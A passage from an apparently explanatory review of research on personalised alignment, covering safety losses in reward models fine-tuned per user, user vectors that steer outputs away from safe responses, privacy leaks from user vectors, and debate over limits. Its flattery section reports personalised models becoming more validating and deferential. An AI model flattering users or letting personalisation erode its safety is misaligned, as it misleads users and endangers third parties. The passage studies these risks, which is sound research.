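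Personalisation can also damage abilities unrelated to users' preferences. The same study took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on one user's choices at a time, and then ran RewardBench, a general test of whether a reward model prefers safe responses and sound reasoning. Scores fell by up to 20% after training on the *Personalized Soups* and PersonalLLM users but hardly changed after training on the Reddit annotators. The *Personalized Soups* preferences concern expertise, detail and style, so those users had not asked for less safety. The model probably lost some of what it had learned earlier as it learned new preferences.

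The test measured how reward models rank existing responses, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would write harmful answers. The result also applies to the most invasive kind of personalisation, in which every user gets a retrained model. Freezing the base model preserves what it learned in training, but a user vector can still steer its output away from safe responses. An operator would need to test safety with many user vectors, including unusual ones, because testing the base model alone would miss the problem.

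### Flattery and private information

People often like to hear that they are right, so a system that learns from their choices may learn to flatter them. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) separates affective alignment (emotional validation and deference) from epistemic alignment (whether the model accepts the user's framing, positions and goals). For each kind, GPT-4o-mini compared a generic response with a personalised one of similar length, and the researchers tested whether the share of comparisons in which it picked the personalised one differed from 50%.

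Personalisation made the models more validating and deferential, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. This distinction matters because a warmer reply is not necessarily less honest. However, these verdicts again come from a language model, and according to the study's own description of the method, such judges favour whichever response comes first. Tests that measure only which answer the user prefers can't detect flattery, because users prefer the flattering answer when the flattery succeeds.

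Privacy tests have mostly examined the personal data that goes into a system. *Puda* (2026) compares recommendations based on a detailed browsing history with ones based on less revealing versions of it. Less data generally meant poorer personalisation, but one reduced version kept 98.2% of the full history's score for matching the user's broad preferences. The reasons given for recommendations based on that version were less well founded. A language model assigned the scores, which correlated at about 0.5 with ratings from eight people.

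There is less evidence about what user vectors themselves reveal. The obvious test is to train a classifier to predict private traits, such as political views or health, from the vectors alone. Cho and Cheong's results suggest that such a classifier would often succeed, since their vectors made a person's Myers-Briggs type detectable in the model's answers. But their method was meant to capture personality, so a vector that stores only a preference for short answers may reveal much less.

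### Who should set the limits

Gârbacea would let style vary between users but not facts or safety. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for limits in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*. They consider effects on society as well as on the user, and warn that unlimited personalisation could reinforce people's biases, enable large-scale profiling and exploit vulnerable people. A user's consent can't justify harm to other people, and it means little if the system has learned how to persuade that user. They leave open where the limits should lie and who should set them.

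A fairly small group of researchers and organisations now chooses what models treat as good behaviour, and Dong and colleagues see personalisation as a way to spread that power more widely. If the same group also sets the limits on personalisation, it may rule out preferences merely because they are unusual. This argument for user choice is strong for matters that affect only the user, such as tone or how much medical detail to give, but much weaker for a request that would help someone harm others, because the people at risk have no say in one user's settings.

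Developers can enforce some limits without restricting the user vector. *One Adapts to Any* warns that a reward model trained only on a user's past feedback may amplify extreme preferences, and suggests placing a shared safety model alongside the personal reward to filter unsafe outputs. A shared filter can block a dangerous answer no matter who asked for it. It is less useful against flattery, because each reply may be harmless and the damage comes from hundreds of replies that all agree with the user.
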